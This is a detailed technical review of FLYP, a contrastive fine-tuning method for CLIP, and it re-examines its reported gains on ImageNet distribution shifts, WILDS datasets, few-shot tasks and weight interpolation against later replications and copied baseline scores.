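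The appendix version seems somewhat more likely to be correct, since LP-FT also beat standard fine-tuning on ViT-B/16. This isn't strong evidence, though, because standard fine-tuning had the better OOD score on ResNet-50. The error hardly affects the conclusion about FLYP, which leads the two methods by 7.3 and 5.5 points OOD and by 1.5 and 0.9 points ID.

A rough check suggests that the large lead isn't simply due to badly trained baselines. The two cross-entropy methods lost 5.0 and 6.8 points on the shifted sets relative to the zero-shot model. Wortsman and colleagues' standard fine-tuning of ViT-L/14 at a higher resolution lost 4.7 points, with a similar gain on ImageNet.

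The biggest difference is again on ImageNet-A, where FLYP scores 68.9% and both baselines score about 56%. LP-FT no longer leads on artwork, and FLYP beats both baselines on all five sets, including ImageNet-R (83.8% against 80.2% for the better baseline) and ImageNet-Sketch (60.2% against 56.8%).

FLYP's OOD gains rise with model size, from 0.7 to 1.9 to at least 5.5 points, but this is weak evidence that FLYP helps larger models more. The comparison includes only three models, one of which has a different architecture, and the ViT-B/16 gain alone varies between 1.9 and 5.4 points across the two studies.

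### Newer results, fresh and copied

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result for FLYP in *The Geometry of Robustness*. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 as a baseline for a new method, and the scores appear to come from fresh runs. FLYP reached 72.15% on ImageNet, 2.7 points below standard fine-tuning at 74.86%. This is the only re-run in which FLYP clearly loses in-distribution accuracy.

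Averaged over the shifted sets ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, FLYP scores 56.27% and standard fine-tuning 55.98%, a negligible difference. FLYP is 1.5 points worse on ImageNetV2 and 1.1 points worse on ImageNet-Sketch, but 3.5 points better on ImageNet-R. The reported average leaves out ImageNet-A, where FLYP scores 30.1% and standard fine-tuning 22.5%.

Chopra and colleagues gave every baseline the same prompts, preprocessing and optimisation schedule. One schedule rarely suits two different losses equally well, so FLYP's low ID score may reflect the shared settings. The result still shows that FLYP does not guarantee an ID gain.

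Other recent papers contain FLYP scores that look like new evidence but are probably copies. Independent runs rarely agree to the last digit. In the two ViT-B/16 experiments described above, for example, FLYP scored 48.1% and 48.5% on ImageNet-A. By that standard:

- Chopra and colleagues' separate ViT-B/16 table repeats Goyal and colleagues' FLYP scores exactly, with a zero added as a second decimal place.
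- Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, list FLYP scores on four shifted sets that match Oh and colleagues' for both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 after rounding. They describe their CLIP models as trained on LAION, but the zero-shot scores are those of OpenAI's ViT-B/16, so this is not a second test on LAION data.
- A different team, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, reproduce Goyal and colleagues' FLYP scores with ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch exchanged.

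Papers normally copy baseline scores from earlier work, which can spread errors. In the 2024 table, the swap makes FLYP's lead over LP-FT on ImageNet-A look like 2.0 points instead of 0.5. The same table gives standard fine-tuning a score of 52.8% over the five sets, which matches neither Goyal and colleagues' baseline nor Oh and colleagues'. FLYP would seem to gain 7.4 points over that score. The *StarFT* appendix also has a mix-up, with standard fine-tuning scores on three of the shifted sets that are identical to Goyal and colleagues' linear probing scores.

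### The fresh runs on one scale

The published averages cover five, four or three test sets, so they cannot be compared directly. Four sets appear in every fresh run with a full table of scores: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. Averaging the published scores over just those four gives:

| Fresh run | Zero-shot (%) | Standard fine-tuning (%) | FLYP (%) | FLYP's gain over standard fine-tuning (points) |
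|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 59.5 | 55.3 | 60.5 | 5.2 |
| Oh and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 43.1 | 41.9 | 42.7 | 0.9 |
| Oh and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 59.5 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 1.9 |
| Oh and colleagues, ViT-L/14 (appendix labels) | 72.0 | 65.2 | 72.8 | 7.6 |
| Chopra and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | 49.9 | 47.6 | 49.7 | 2.1 |

In every run, FLYP's average stays within 1.2 points of the zero-shot model's, while standard fine-tuning lowers the average by 0.7 to 6.8 points. FLYP's gain over standard fine-tuning therefore depends mostly on how much standard fine-tuning loses, which would explain why estimates of the gain vary so much even for the same model.

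In each run, FLYP stays level with the zero-shot model on average only because a large improvement on ImageNetV2 offsets losses elsewhere. Excluding ImageNetV2, FLYP averages between 1.8 and 4.5 points below the zero-shot model. Accuracy falls most on ImageNet-R, by 4.0 points with ViT-L/14, 4.5 with ViT-B/32, about 6.3 in both ViT-B/16 experiments and 9.2 with ResNet-50.

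## How much does it gain on wildlife-camera and satellite images?

FLYP's gains on the two WILDS datasets are smaller and less certain than on ImageNet's shifted variants. In the original experiment, FLYP clearly beat standard fine-tuning on photographs from familiar wildlife cameras but hardly beat it on those from new cameras. On satellite images, it gained only out of distribution, and that gain disappeared in a later re-run.

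### The original experiment

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 separately on iWildCam and FMoW. These are the scores without weight interpolation, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs:

| Method | iWildCam ID (macro F1) | FMoW ID (accuracy, %) | iWildCam OOD (macro F1) | FMoW OOD (worst region, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Linear probing | 44.5 ± 0.6 | 48.2 ± 0.1 | 31.1 ± 0.4 | 30.5 ± 0.3 |
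| Standard fine-tuning | 48.1 ± 0.5 | 68.5 ± 0.1 | 35.0 ± 0.5 | 39.2 ± 0.7 |
| L2-SP | 48.6 ± 0.4 | 68.6 ± 0.1 | 35.3 ± 0.3 | 39.4 ± 0.6 |
| LP-FT | 49.7 ± 0.5 | 68.4 ± 0.2 | 34.7 ± 0.4 | 40.4 ± 1.0 |
| FLYP | 52.2 ± 0.6 | 68.6 ± 0.2 | 35.6 ± 1.2 | 41.3 ± 0.8 |

The margin of error on a difference between two methods is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared margins. By this estimate, FLYP's gain over standard fine-tuning is 4.1 ± 0.8 points on familiar cameras, which is clearly real, and 0.6 ± 1.3 on new cameras, which is compatible with no gain. On FMoW, the ID gain is 0.1 ± 0.2 and the OOD gain is 2.1 ± 1.1, so only the OOD gain exceeds its margin. FLYP's OOD lead over LP-FT is 0.9 points on both datasets, with a margin of about 1.3.

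FLYP's results on new cameras also vary more from run to run than those of any other method in the table. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a single FLYP run has about a 30% chance of doing worse on new cameras than a single run of standard fine-tuning.

These margins do not include the variation from the choice of training settings, which matters on both datasets. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that validation performance on iWildCam is only weakly correlated with test performance, and that minor hyperparameter changes improve the baselines by a relatively large amount, mainly on FMoW. Some of FLYP's 2.1-point gain on FMoW could therefore come from settings that happened to score best on the validation data.

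Goyal and colleagues' appendix contains a second set of scores, from an experiment that added cross-entropy to FLYP's loss. In that experiment, plain FLYP reaches 53.0 ID and 38.1 OOD on iWildCam, against 48.0 and 34.8 for standard fine-tuning. On FMoW, the OOD scores are 40.8% for FLYP and 39.5% for standard fine-tuning. The OOD gain is therefore 3.3 points on iWildCam and 1.3 on FMoW, whereas FMoW had the larger gain in the first set. The appendix gives no margins of error for these scores, and it is unclear whether they include interpolation, which could account for part of the change on iWildCam.

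The large ID gain on iWildCam may come partly from how the contrastive loss weights classes by frequency, which should help with rare species and so raise macro F1. Plain accuracy or per-species scores would help test this, but Goyal and colleagues report neither for iWildCam.

### A less favourable re-run

Two later papers give FLYP lower scores on iWildCam ID and FMoW OOD, but they are not two separate replications. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, state that they took their figures for standard fine-tuning and FLYP from the StarFT paper by Kim and colleagues. The table compares that paper's scores with the original ones:

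| Test | Original: standard | Original: FLYP | StarFT paper: standard | StarFT paper: FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam ID | 48.1 | 52.2 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| iWildCam OOD | 35.0 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 36.6 |
| FMoW ID | 68.5 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| FMoW OOD | 39.2 | 41.3 | 40.2 | 40.1 |

Kim and colleagues probably trained these models themselves. Their FLYP scores on ImageNet look copied, but their iWildCam scores match neither of the two sets that Goyal and colleagues report, and their appendix gives training settings for both WILDS datasets. One FLYP score, 68.56% on FMoW ID, appears in both papers. This could easily be a coincidence, since FLYP and standard fine-tuning score within about 0.1 points of each other on that test in both papers.

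In Kim and colleagues' re-run, FLYP's in-distribution gain on iWildCam shrinks from 4.1 points to 1.3, and its out-of-distribution gain on FMoW disappears. Its gain on iWildCam images from new cameras is about 1 point, slightly larger than in the original. Kim and colleagues give no error margins for these scores, so a difference of about 1 point means little.

FLYP's lower ID score in the re-run may be due to training settings that did not suit it. Kim and colleagues list a single configuration for both datasets (a learning rate of 0.00001, weight decay of 0.2 and up to 20 epochs) and mention no separate search for each method, whereas Goyal and colleagues tried 25 combinations for each. The re-run's settings did suit standard fine-tuning on FMoW well enough to raise its OOD accuracy by a point.

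The StarFT paper also gives inconsistent scores for standard fine-tuning on iWildCam ID, with 45.2 in the main text and 47.22 in the appendix. With the lower figure, FLYP's gain would be 3.3 points, much closer to the gain originally reported.

CaRot, a newer method that adds two terms to FLYP's loss, did very badly in Kim and colleagues' experiments, with OOD scores of 29.2 on iWildCam and 26.8% on FMoW. It trains the model to match a running average of its own weights that starts from the zero-shot model. Kim and colleagues attribute the low scores to this starting point, because the zero-shot model is so poor at both tasks.

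In their own runs, Morelli and colleagues used cross-entropy and did not train the text encoder. With a simple penalty on how far each image's vector moves from its pretrained value, they reached 42.8% OOD on FMoW, higher than any FLYP score above for the same model. The penalty did not help on new wildlife cameras, where the score was 34.7. Their main method, SAE-FT, uses a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks the image vector into more interpretable parts) to limit which features of the vector can change. It matched the simple penalty on FMoW and scored 38.1 on new cameras, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs.

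### What the headline average contains

Goyal and colleagues' abstract reports that FLYP beats standard fine-tuning by 4.2 points OOD, averaged over seven datasets. Five of those seven are ImageNet variants, so ImageNet dominates the average:

| FLYP's OOD gain (points) | Over standard fine-tuning, no interpolation | Over LP-FT, no interpolation | Over LP-FT, with interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
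| Five ImageNet variants (mean) | 5.4 | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| iWildCam | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| FMoW | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean of the seven test sets | 4.2 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Mean with each training dataset counted once | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The five ImageNet variants account for about 91% of the 4.2-point average gain. All five test the same fine-tuned model, so counting them separately gives that model five times the weight of the iWildCam or FMoW model. Counting each training dataset once reduces the average gain to 2.7 points. Both averages also mix plain accuracy, macro F1 and worst-region accuracy, so a point measures different things on different datasets.

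Without interpolation, FLYP slightly trails LP-FT on ImageNet and slightly leads it on the WILDS datasets. These differences cancel out in the average, so FLYP's 1.3-point average lead appears only with interpolation. The FMoW figure is the same in both LP-FT columns because interpolation, with alpha chosen on ID validation data, gave no gain there.

Unlike the OOD average, the ID average counts each of the three training datasets once. FLYP's average ID gain over standard fine-tuning is 1.8 points, the mean of gains of 1.2 on ImageNet, 4.1 on iWildCam and 0.1 on FMoW. Most of the ID gain therefore comes from wildlife photographs, whereas the OOD average comes mostly from ImageNet.

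In the re-runs, Oh and colleagues found an OOD gain of 1.9 points on the same five ImageNet variants, and Kim and colleagues found gains of about 1.0 and −0.1 points on the WILDS datasets. Weighted in the same way, these average 1.5 points, roughly a third of the published 4.2. This average is only a rough check because the two teams used different settings.

### The leaderboard result

The abstract also reports the highest scores on iWildCam at the time, 59.9 ID and 46.0 OOD. The previous leader on the WILDS leaderboard, Model Soups, had 57.6 and 43.3. Model Soups averages the weights of more than 70 models fine-tuned with different settings. The new result took considerably less computation because it used only one fine-tuned model, interpolated with the pretrained one.

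However, the two entries used different image encoders. Model Soups used ViT-L, while FLYP used the version of ViT-L/14 that takes images of 336 × 336 pixels instead of 224 × 224. That version divides each image into 576 patches instead of 256, which could well help with a small animal in a large scene. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge the difference and point to their ViT-B/16 results as evidence that FLYP also gains when the encoder is the same. Those results support a gain, but on new cameras it is only 0.6 points without interpolation and 2.1 with it.

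Scores for the lower-resolution model suggest that FLYP's loss may explain little of the lead. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) lists FLYP with the lower-resolution ViT-L/14 at 41.9 on new cameras and 46.0% in FMoW's worst region. The leaderboard entries for ordinary training with ViT-L are nearly the same, at 41.4 and 46.1%. The comparison is not controlled, and the 2025 paper's set-up probably differs from Goyal and colleagues', because its zero-shot scores for ViT-B/16 are lower than theirs. Still, FLYP improves by 4.1 points from the lower-resolution ViT-L/14 to the higher-resolution one, which is more than its 2.7-point lead over Model Soups.

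### AutoFT and its extra data

FLYP held the iWildCam record until at least January 2024, when *AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) raised the OOD score by 6.0 points to 52.0. Both results used the same high-resolution model with interpolation. On FMoW, *AutoFT* reached 51.8%, beating the previous best by 1.5 points. Freeze-Embed, which keeps the model's embedding layer fixed during fine-tuning, had set that earlier record.

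AutoFT searches for a loss instead of fixing one in advance. The loss is a weighted sum of nine terms:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i L_i$$

The terms are cross-entropy, another classification loss called hinge loss, CLIP's contrastive loss, two terms that act on the model's confidence, two that penalise large weights, and two that penalise distance from the pretrained weights. Putting almost all the weight on the contrastive term would amount to FLYP. For the WILDS datasets, the search works as follows:

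1. Pick values for the nine coefficients, the learning rate, the weight decay and the random seed.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained model for just 10 steps with those values.
3. Score the result on 1,000 OOD validation images.
4. Repeat for 500 trials, using the earlier scores to guide the next choice.
5. Fine-tune the pretrained model in full with the best values found.

Choi and colleagues say their method adds no more than 5% to the computation on most benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with 500 trials of 10 steps each. At the usual batch size of 256, those trials would take about ten passes through iWildCam's training photographs. For the record-setting runs, they saved computation by reusing the coefficients they had found with the smaller ViT-B/16.

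AutoFT's 1,000 OOD validation images matter because Goyal and colleagues allowed FLYP no OOD data, even for choosing settings. Using these images is legitimate, since they do not come from the test distribution and WILDS supplies them for this kind of use. But they show directly which settings work on unfamiliar cameras, while ID validation on iWildCam is only a weak guide to this.

Choi and colleagues tested how much this information helped. With ViT-B/16 and no interpolation, AutoFT scored 38.3 on new cameras, 2.7 points above FLYP. When they repeated the search with ID validation data, AutoFT scored 35.8, almost the same as FLYP's 35.6. The ID scores were also nearly equal, at 52.3 and 52.2. Nearly all of AutoFT's advantage over FLYP therefore depended on the OOD images. With only 200 of them, AutoFT scored 37.2.

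A fair comparison would also use the same 1,000 images to choose among FLYP's 25 settings. Choi and colleagues do not report this test. Their table repeats the FLYP scores from Goyal and colleagues, including the margins, so it is not a replication of FLYP either.

The search did not find a loss that works better in general. When Choi and colleagues trained on iWildCam with the loss found for FMoW, the OOD score was 35.5, level with FLYP. AutoFT is also less accurate than FLYP on in-distribution data. With ViT-B/16 and no interpolation, it scores 1.2 points lower on iWildCam and 1.5 points lower on FMoW.

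### The best results since

*Dual Risk Minimization* (DRM) matches AutoFT's score on new cameras and has the highest FMoW score among these methods:

| Method | Image encoder | iWildCam OOD (macro F1) | FMoW OOD (worst region, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ViT-L | 41.4 | 46.1 |
| Model Soups | ViT-L | 43.3 | 47.6 |
| FLYP | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 46.0 | not reported |
| Freeze-Embed | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | not reported | 50.3 |
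| AutoFT | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| DRM | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 51.8 | 53.1 |

These appear to be the best published OOD scores on the two datasets, though some newer papers use different metrics. For example, *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* reports plain accuracy on both, so its results are not comparable with these.

DRM's settings were chosen using ID validation data, so comparing FLYP with DRM is fairer than comparing it with AutoFT. DRM adds a second loss meant to make the model rely more on the animal or building and less on the background. GPT-4 writes a short visual description of each class, leaving out its surroundings. For a cougar, it wrote "a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head." The pretrained CLIP model then compares each training image with these descriptions, and the similarities become soft labels, which spread probability over several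 classes. Fine-tuning uses both the soft labels and the ordinary ones. In the DRM paper's experiments, with the same image encoder, DRM beat the best competing method by 4.7 points on new cameras and by 2.4 points in FMoW's worst region.

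## Does it help with few labelled images or only two classes?

FLYP beats the other fine-tuning methods with as few as 16 labelled images per class, even when there are only two classes. With 4 images per class, its lead is mostly too small to trust. With all the training data, FLYP is far ahead of standard fine-tuning on some datasets, but LP-FT does about as well as FLYP on those where both were tested.

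### Two tasks with two classes

Goyal and colleagues ran their few-shot experiments mainly on two datasets, training on a handful of labelled examples per class. PatchCamelyon contains digital pathology images, and the task is to detect metastatic tumour tissue. Rendered SST2 contains images of text, and the task is to classify the text's sentiment as positive or negative. Zero-shot CLIP does only slightly better than guessing on both datasets.

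For each experiment, they drew 4, 16 or 32 training images per class at random, with an equal number for validation, and repeated this 50 times. These are the mean accuracies (%) for ViT-B/16, with the spread in brackets as published:

| Task and examples per class | Zero-shot | Linear probing | Standard fine-tuning | LP-FT | FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon, 4 | 56.5 | 60.4 (4.0) | 63.1 (5.5) | 62.7 (5.3) | 66.9 (5.0) |
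| PatchCamelyon, 16 | 56.5 | 64.4 (3.7) | 71.6 (4.6) | 69.8 (5.3) | 74.5 (2.0) |
| PatchCamelyon, 32 | 56.5 | 67.0 (4.4) | 75.2 (3.7) | 73.9 (4.6) | 76.4 (2.4) |
| SST2, 4 | 60.5 | 60.8 (1.8) | 61.1 (0.7) | 60.9 (2.4) | 61.3 (2.7) |
| SST2, 16 | 60.5 | 61.9 (1.4) | 62.4 (1.6) | 62.9 (1.9) | 65.6 (2.1) |
| SST2, 32 | 60.5 | 62.9 (1.3) | 63.4 (1.9) | 63.6 (1.4) | 68.0 (1.7) |

FLYP has the highest mean in every row. Its biggest lead is on SST2 with 32 examples per class, where it improves on the zero-shot model by 7.5 points, compared with 3.1 points for LP-FT.

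### What the brackets mean

The smaller leads are hard to judge because Goyal and colleagues do not say what the brackets measure in the 50-run experiments. They say they report 95% confidence intervals for experiments with five runs.

The bracketed numbers for ViT-B/16 are almost certainly standard deviations across the draws. For example, standard fine-tuning with 4 images per class on PatchCamelyon scores 63.1 (5.5). If 5.5 were a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 50 runs, the runs would have a standard deviation of about 20 points. But with a mean of 63.1, the standard deviation would be only 19 even if every run scored either 50%, which is guessing, or 90%, which is about the best any method reaches with the full training set. A larger standard deviation would require many runs to do much worse than guessing.

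For the larger ViT-L/14, the brackets are much smaller, between 0.1 and 1.2. Most are close to what one gets by dividing the ViT-B/16 figures by the square root of 50, so they are probably standard errors of the mean. On these readings, FLYP's lead over the best other method, with an approximate 95% margin, is:

| Task and examples per class | Lead with ViT-B/16 (points) | Lead with ViT-L/14 (points) |
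|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon, 4 | 3.8 ± 2.1 | 0.3 ± 2.8 |
| PatchCamelyon, 16 | 2.9 ± 1.4 | 2.9 ± 2.6 |
| PatchCamelyon, 32 | 1.2 ± 1.2 | 3.1 ± 1.7 |
| SST2, 4 | 0.2 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 1.5 |
| SST2, 16 | 2.7 ± 0.8 | 2.5 ± 1.8 |
| SST2, 32 | 4.4 ± 0.6 | 4.2 ± 1.4 |

With 16 or 32 examples per class, the lead exceeds its margin in seven of eight comparisons. With 4 examples, it does so only for ViT-B/16 on PatchCamelyon, and that gain does not appear with the larger model. The SST2 result with 32 examples is the most secure because it is almost the same for both models, and for ViT-B/16 it would exceed its margin even if the bracketed figures were confidence intervals.

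These margins are averages over 50 draws, but someone with a real few-shot problem has only one draw. If runs are independent and roughly normally distributed, a single FLYP run has about a 70% chance of beating a single run of standard fine-tuning on PatchCamelyon with 4 examples per class, and about a 98% chance of beating a single LP-FT run on SST2 with 32 per class.

That person would also struggle to choose the training settings as well as Goyal and colleagues did. They picked the settings with the lowest validation loss averaged over all 50 draws, which used up to 400 labelled validation images in the 4-example experiments and up to 3,200 in the 32-example ones. Every method had this advantage, so it doesn't obviously favour FLYP, but the scores are probably higher than one would get in practice. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) argue in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*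 that a realistic few-shot test should have no labelled validation set for the task.

### Why the two-class results are surprising

With two equally common classes, each makes up about half of a batch. For a given tumour image, FLYP's loss therefore treats nearly half of the other prompts as wrong matches even though they name the right class. One would expect such contradictory training to do harm. *Learning from Failures* (2026), which trains a model for multimodal retrieval, tries to avoid this by pooling four image-classification datasets before drawing batches. One of the four, HatefulMemes, has only two classes, and pooling makes a batch less likely to contain many examples of the same class.

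FLYP works despite these collisions partly because PatchCamelyon and SST2 each have a single prompt template, so in a balanced batch the collisions cancel out in the image-to-text half of the loss. Batches in the few-shot experiments should be very close to balanced, because each training set has only 8 to 64 images, with both classes equally represented, and fits into a single batch of 256.

This explains why the collisions do little damage, but not why FLYP performs better. If the image-to-text half of the loss gives the same gradient as two-class cross-entropy, the gain on SST2 has to come from something else, such as the text-to-image half or training the text encoder.

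FLYP also holds up with the full PatchCamelyon training set, where it reaches 90.3%, compared with 89.1% for standard fine-tuning and 89.0% for LP-FT.

### Few-shot ImageNet

Collisions are much less of a problem with 1,000 classes. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 4, 16 and 32 images per ImageNet class and measured average accuracy on the five shifted sets. FLYP beat LP-FT by 1.5 points with 4 images per class and by 0.8 with 16. It was also ahead with 32, but they don't report the margin.

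All of these gains are with weight interpolation and are reported without margins of error. The differences between methods are also small. The whole chart for 4 images per class spans only about 3 points of ImageNet accuracy, starting near the zero-shot model's 68.3%.

FLYP may have less room to improve on standard fine-tuning when training data is scarce. Its OOD gain with the full ImageNet training set came mostly from avoiding the drop in OOD accuracy that standard fine-tuning causes, and that drop can be small in few-shot training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model's image encoder with cross-entropy on 16 images per class, starting from the zero-shot head. It averaged 59.3% on the four shifted sets other than ObjectNet, almost the same as the zero-shot model's 59.5%. However, they chose when to stop training with a method designed to preserve accuracy on other data, and training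 for longer made the model noticeably worse.

### A newer few-shot comparison

The most useful recent test that includes FLYP is in *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (Enomoto and Yamaguchi, 2026), which fine-tuned the ResNet-50 version of CLIP on 13 datasets with 1 to 32 labelled images per class. With 4 images per class, FLYP averaged 52.6%, less than 2 points above the 50.8% average of the paper's zero-shot scores on the same datasets.

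Short training may be part of the reason. Every method ran for 50 epochs with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00001. A ten-class dataset with 4 images per class has 40 images, which fit in one batch, so 50 epochs amount to 50 updates. Goyal and colleagues instead searched over 25 combinations of settings.

Enomoto and Yamaguchi's own method averaged 56.0% with 4 images per class, 3.4 points more than FLYP. It keeps a contrastive loss but replaces FLYP's templates with captions of each training image's general appearance, shape and texture, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It also adds a loss term that counts captions of the same class as correct matches. At test time, the average of a class's caption vectors replaces its prompt vector.

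The captions seem to matter most. In a test on three datasets with 8 images per class, the method averaged 71.4% with captions and 67.3% with templates. On the pet dataset, fine-tuning with templates lowered the score from the zero-shot model's 80.6% to 77.9%.

With very few images, CLIP did better without fine-tuning. On eight of the datasets, Enomoto and Yamaguchi left CLIP unchanged and averaged the caption vectors for each class. This scored 60.8% with 8 images per class, compared with 57.5% for their fine-tuned model, and it beat every fine-tuned method, including FLYP, with 1, 4 or 8 images. Fine-tuning caught up at 16 images and did better at 32. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the captions bring in knowledge from a much stronger model, but FLYP's templates are a weak source of information when labelled images are scarce.

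### The optimiser may matter as much as the loss

All of these experiments used AdamW, which could be a poor choice for few-shot training. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) trained both of CLIP's encoders with cross-entropy on 1 to 16 images per class across 11 datasets. With their fixed settings, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) improved substantially on the zero-shot model, but Adam, which AdamW is based on, often fell far below it.

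Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate. With only a few images, this estimate is too small, so the updates are too large. On three datasets with one image per class, Adam's first update was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's. Mrabah and colleagues scaled down Adam's learning rate so that its first update matched SGD's. Over six datasets, this raised Adam's average accuracy from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above SGD's 74.9%.

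Such a collapse does not explain FLYP's few-shot lead. A lower learning rate also prevents it, and Goyal and colleagues tried rates down to 0.000001, a hundredth of the fixed rate at which training with Adam collapsed. Their standard fine-tuning scored above the zero-shot model in every two-class experiment. But their search was coarse, and a finer one or a different optimiser could change some of the 1- to 4-point gaps.

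### Ordinary transfer with all the training data

Goyal and colleagues also compared the methods on six datasets with the full training set, looking only at ID performance. FLYP scored highest on five of them, including ImageNet and iWildCam. The accuracies (%) on the other four, with 95% confidence intervals, are:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Linear probing | Standard fine-tuning | LP-FT | FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
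| PatchCamelyon | 56.5 | 82.6 ± 0.1 | 89.1 ± 1.3 | 89.0 ± 0.6 | 90.3 ± 0.3 |
| Caltech101 | 87.7 | 94.8 ± 0.0 | 97.2 ± 0.1 | 96.9 ± 0.6 | 97.6 ± 0.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 64.4 | 83.1 ± 0.0 | 84.4 ± 0.3 | 89.4 ± 0.1 | 89.6 ± 0.3 |
| Flowers102 | 71.2 | 95.9 ± 0.0 | 90.4 ± 0.5 | 97.9 ± 0.1 | 97.7 ± 0.1 |

The paper's text reports a 1.2-point gain over the most competitive baseline on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, but its table shows a gain of only 0.4 points.

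FLYP's large gains over standard fine-tuning are on Stanford Cars (5.2 points) and Flowers102 (7.3 points), where the model must tell apart 196 kinds of car and 102 kinds of flower. StarFT reports a similar pattern, with gains of 4.8 points on cars, 4.7 on flowers and only 0.1 on Caltech101.

Enomoto and Yamaguchi's full-data results show the pattern on a wider range of datasets. Averaged over 12 of them, FLYP beat standard fine-tuning by 4.1 points with ResNet-50 and by 2.3 with ViT-B/32. Nearly all of that came from four datasets of similar-looking classes with few images each:

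| Dataset | Training images per class | FLYP's gain, ResNet-50 (points) | FLYP's gain, ViT-B/32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 10 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 27 | 10.7 | 7.2 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 33 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 37 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| Mean of the other eight | 40 to 4,500 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Having few labelled images does not guarantee a large gain. Caltech101 and DTD, a dataset of textures, have about 40 images per class, yet FLYP gained at most 2 points on either. On EuroSAT, which has ten easily separated classes of satellite images, both methods scored between 98% and 99%.

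These large gains probably come more from a weakness of standard fine-tuning than from a special strength of the contrastive loss. On Flowers102, Goyal and colleagues' linear probe beat standard fine-tuning by 5.5 points without changing the encoder. LP-FT, which starts from such a probe, was 0.2 points better than FLYP on flowers and 0.2 points worse on cars. Both methods avoid the weakness, and FLYP does so without a separate training stage. Enomoto and Yamaguchi did not include LP-FT as a baseline, so their results don't show whether it would also match FLYP on birds and aircraft.

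## What does averaging with the pretrained weights add?

Averaging FLYP's weights with CLIP's pretrained weights adds 3 to 4 points to its mean accuracy on the five shifted ImageNet sets and barely changes its ImageNet accuracy. Standard fine-tuning gains more from averaging, which cuts FLYP's lead over it to between 1 and 2 points. LP-FT gains the least and falls behind FLYP. On the WILDS datasets, the benefit varies a lot between experiments.

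### How the averaging works

Write $\theta_0$ for the pretrained weights, $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned weights and α for the mixing coefficient. The interpolated model has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, for example, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.25.

When fine-tuning changes only the head, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the class scores of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, because the scores depend linearly on the head. Wortsman and colleagues used this simpler case to study why averaging helps. The two models make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident on the kind of data it handles better. When they disagree, the averaged model's prediction usually matches the fine-tuned model's on ImageNet and the zero-shot model's on the shifted datasets, except ImageNetV2.

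A network's output is not linear in its weights, so averaging weights could easily fail. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starting points typically gives a model no better than guessing. A fine-tuned CLIP model starts from the pretrained weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two models. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, Wortsman and colleagues found that every averaged model was at least as accurate as the matching weighted average of the two models' accuracies, though they leave open exactly why.

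For standard fine-tuning, their code averages every weight, including the head. FLYP uses a text encoder instead of a separate head, and it is less clear how its weights are averaged. Goyal and colleagues give the formula only for the image encoder, and the training commands released with FLYP include no interpolation step. The natural approach is to average both encoders, then compute the class vectors with the averaged text encoder. Keeping the fine-tuned text encoder throughout would not recover the zero-shot model at α = 0.

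Some earlier evidence suggested that averaging works after contrastive fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues tried it on BASIC-L, which had lost 7.8 points on the shifted sets. With α = 0.5, the model regained over 7 points and improved by 0.4 points on ImageNet.

### The curve from pretrained to fine-tuned

Each value of α gives a model with its own ID and OOD accuracy. Plotting one against the other traces a curve from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned one. These are some of the points that Wortsman and colleagues measured for ViT-B/16 with standard fine-tuning, in percent:

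| α | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 53.8 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| 0.6 | 82.4 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 61.9 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 47.4 | 60.6 |
| 0.8 | 82.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 44.6 | 58.9 |
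| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 53.8 |

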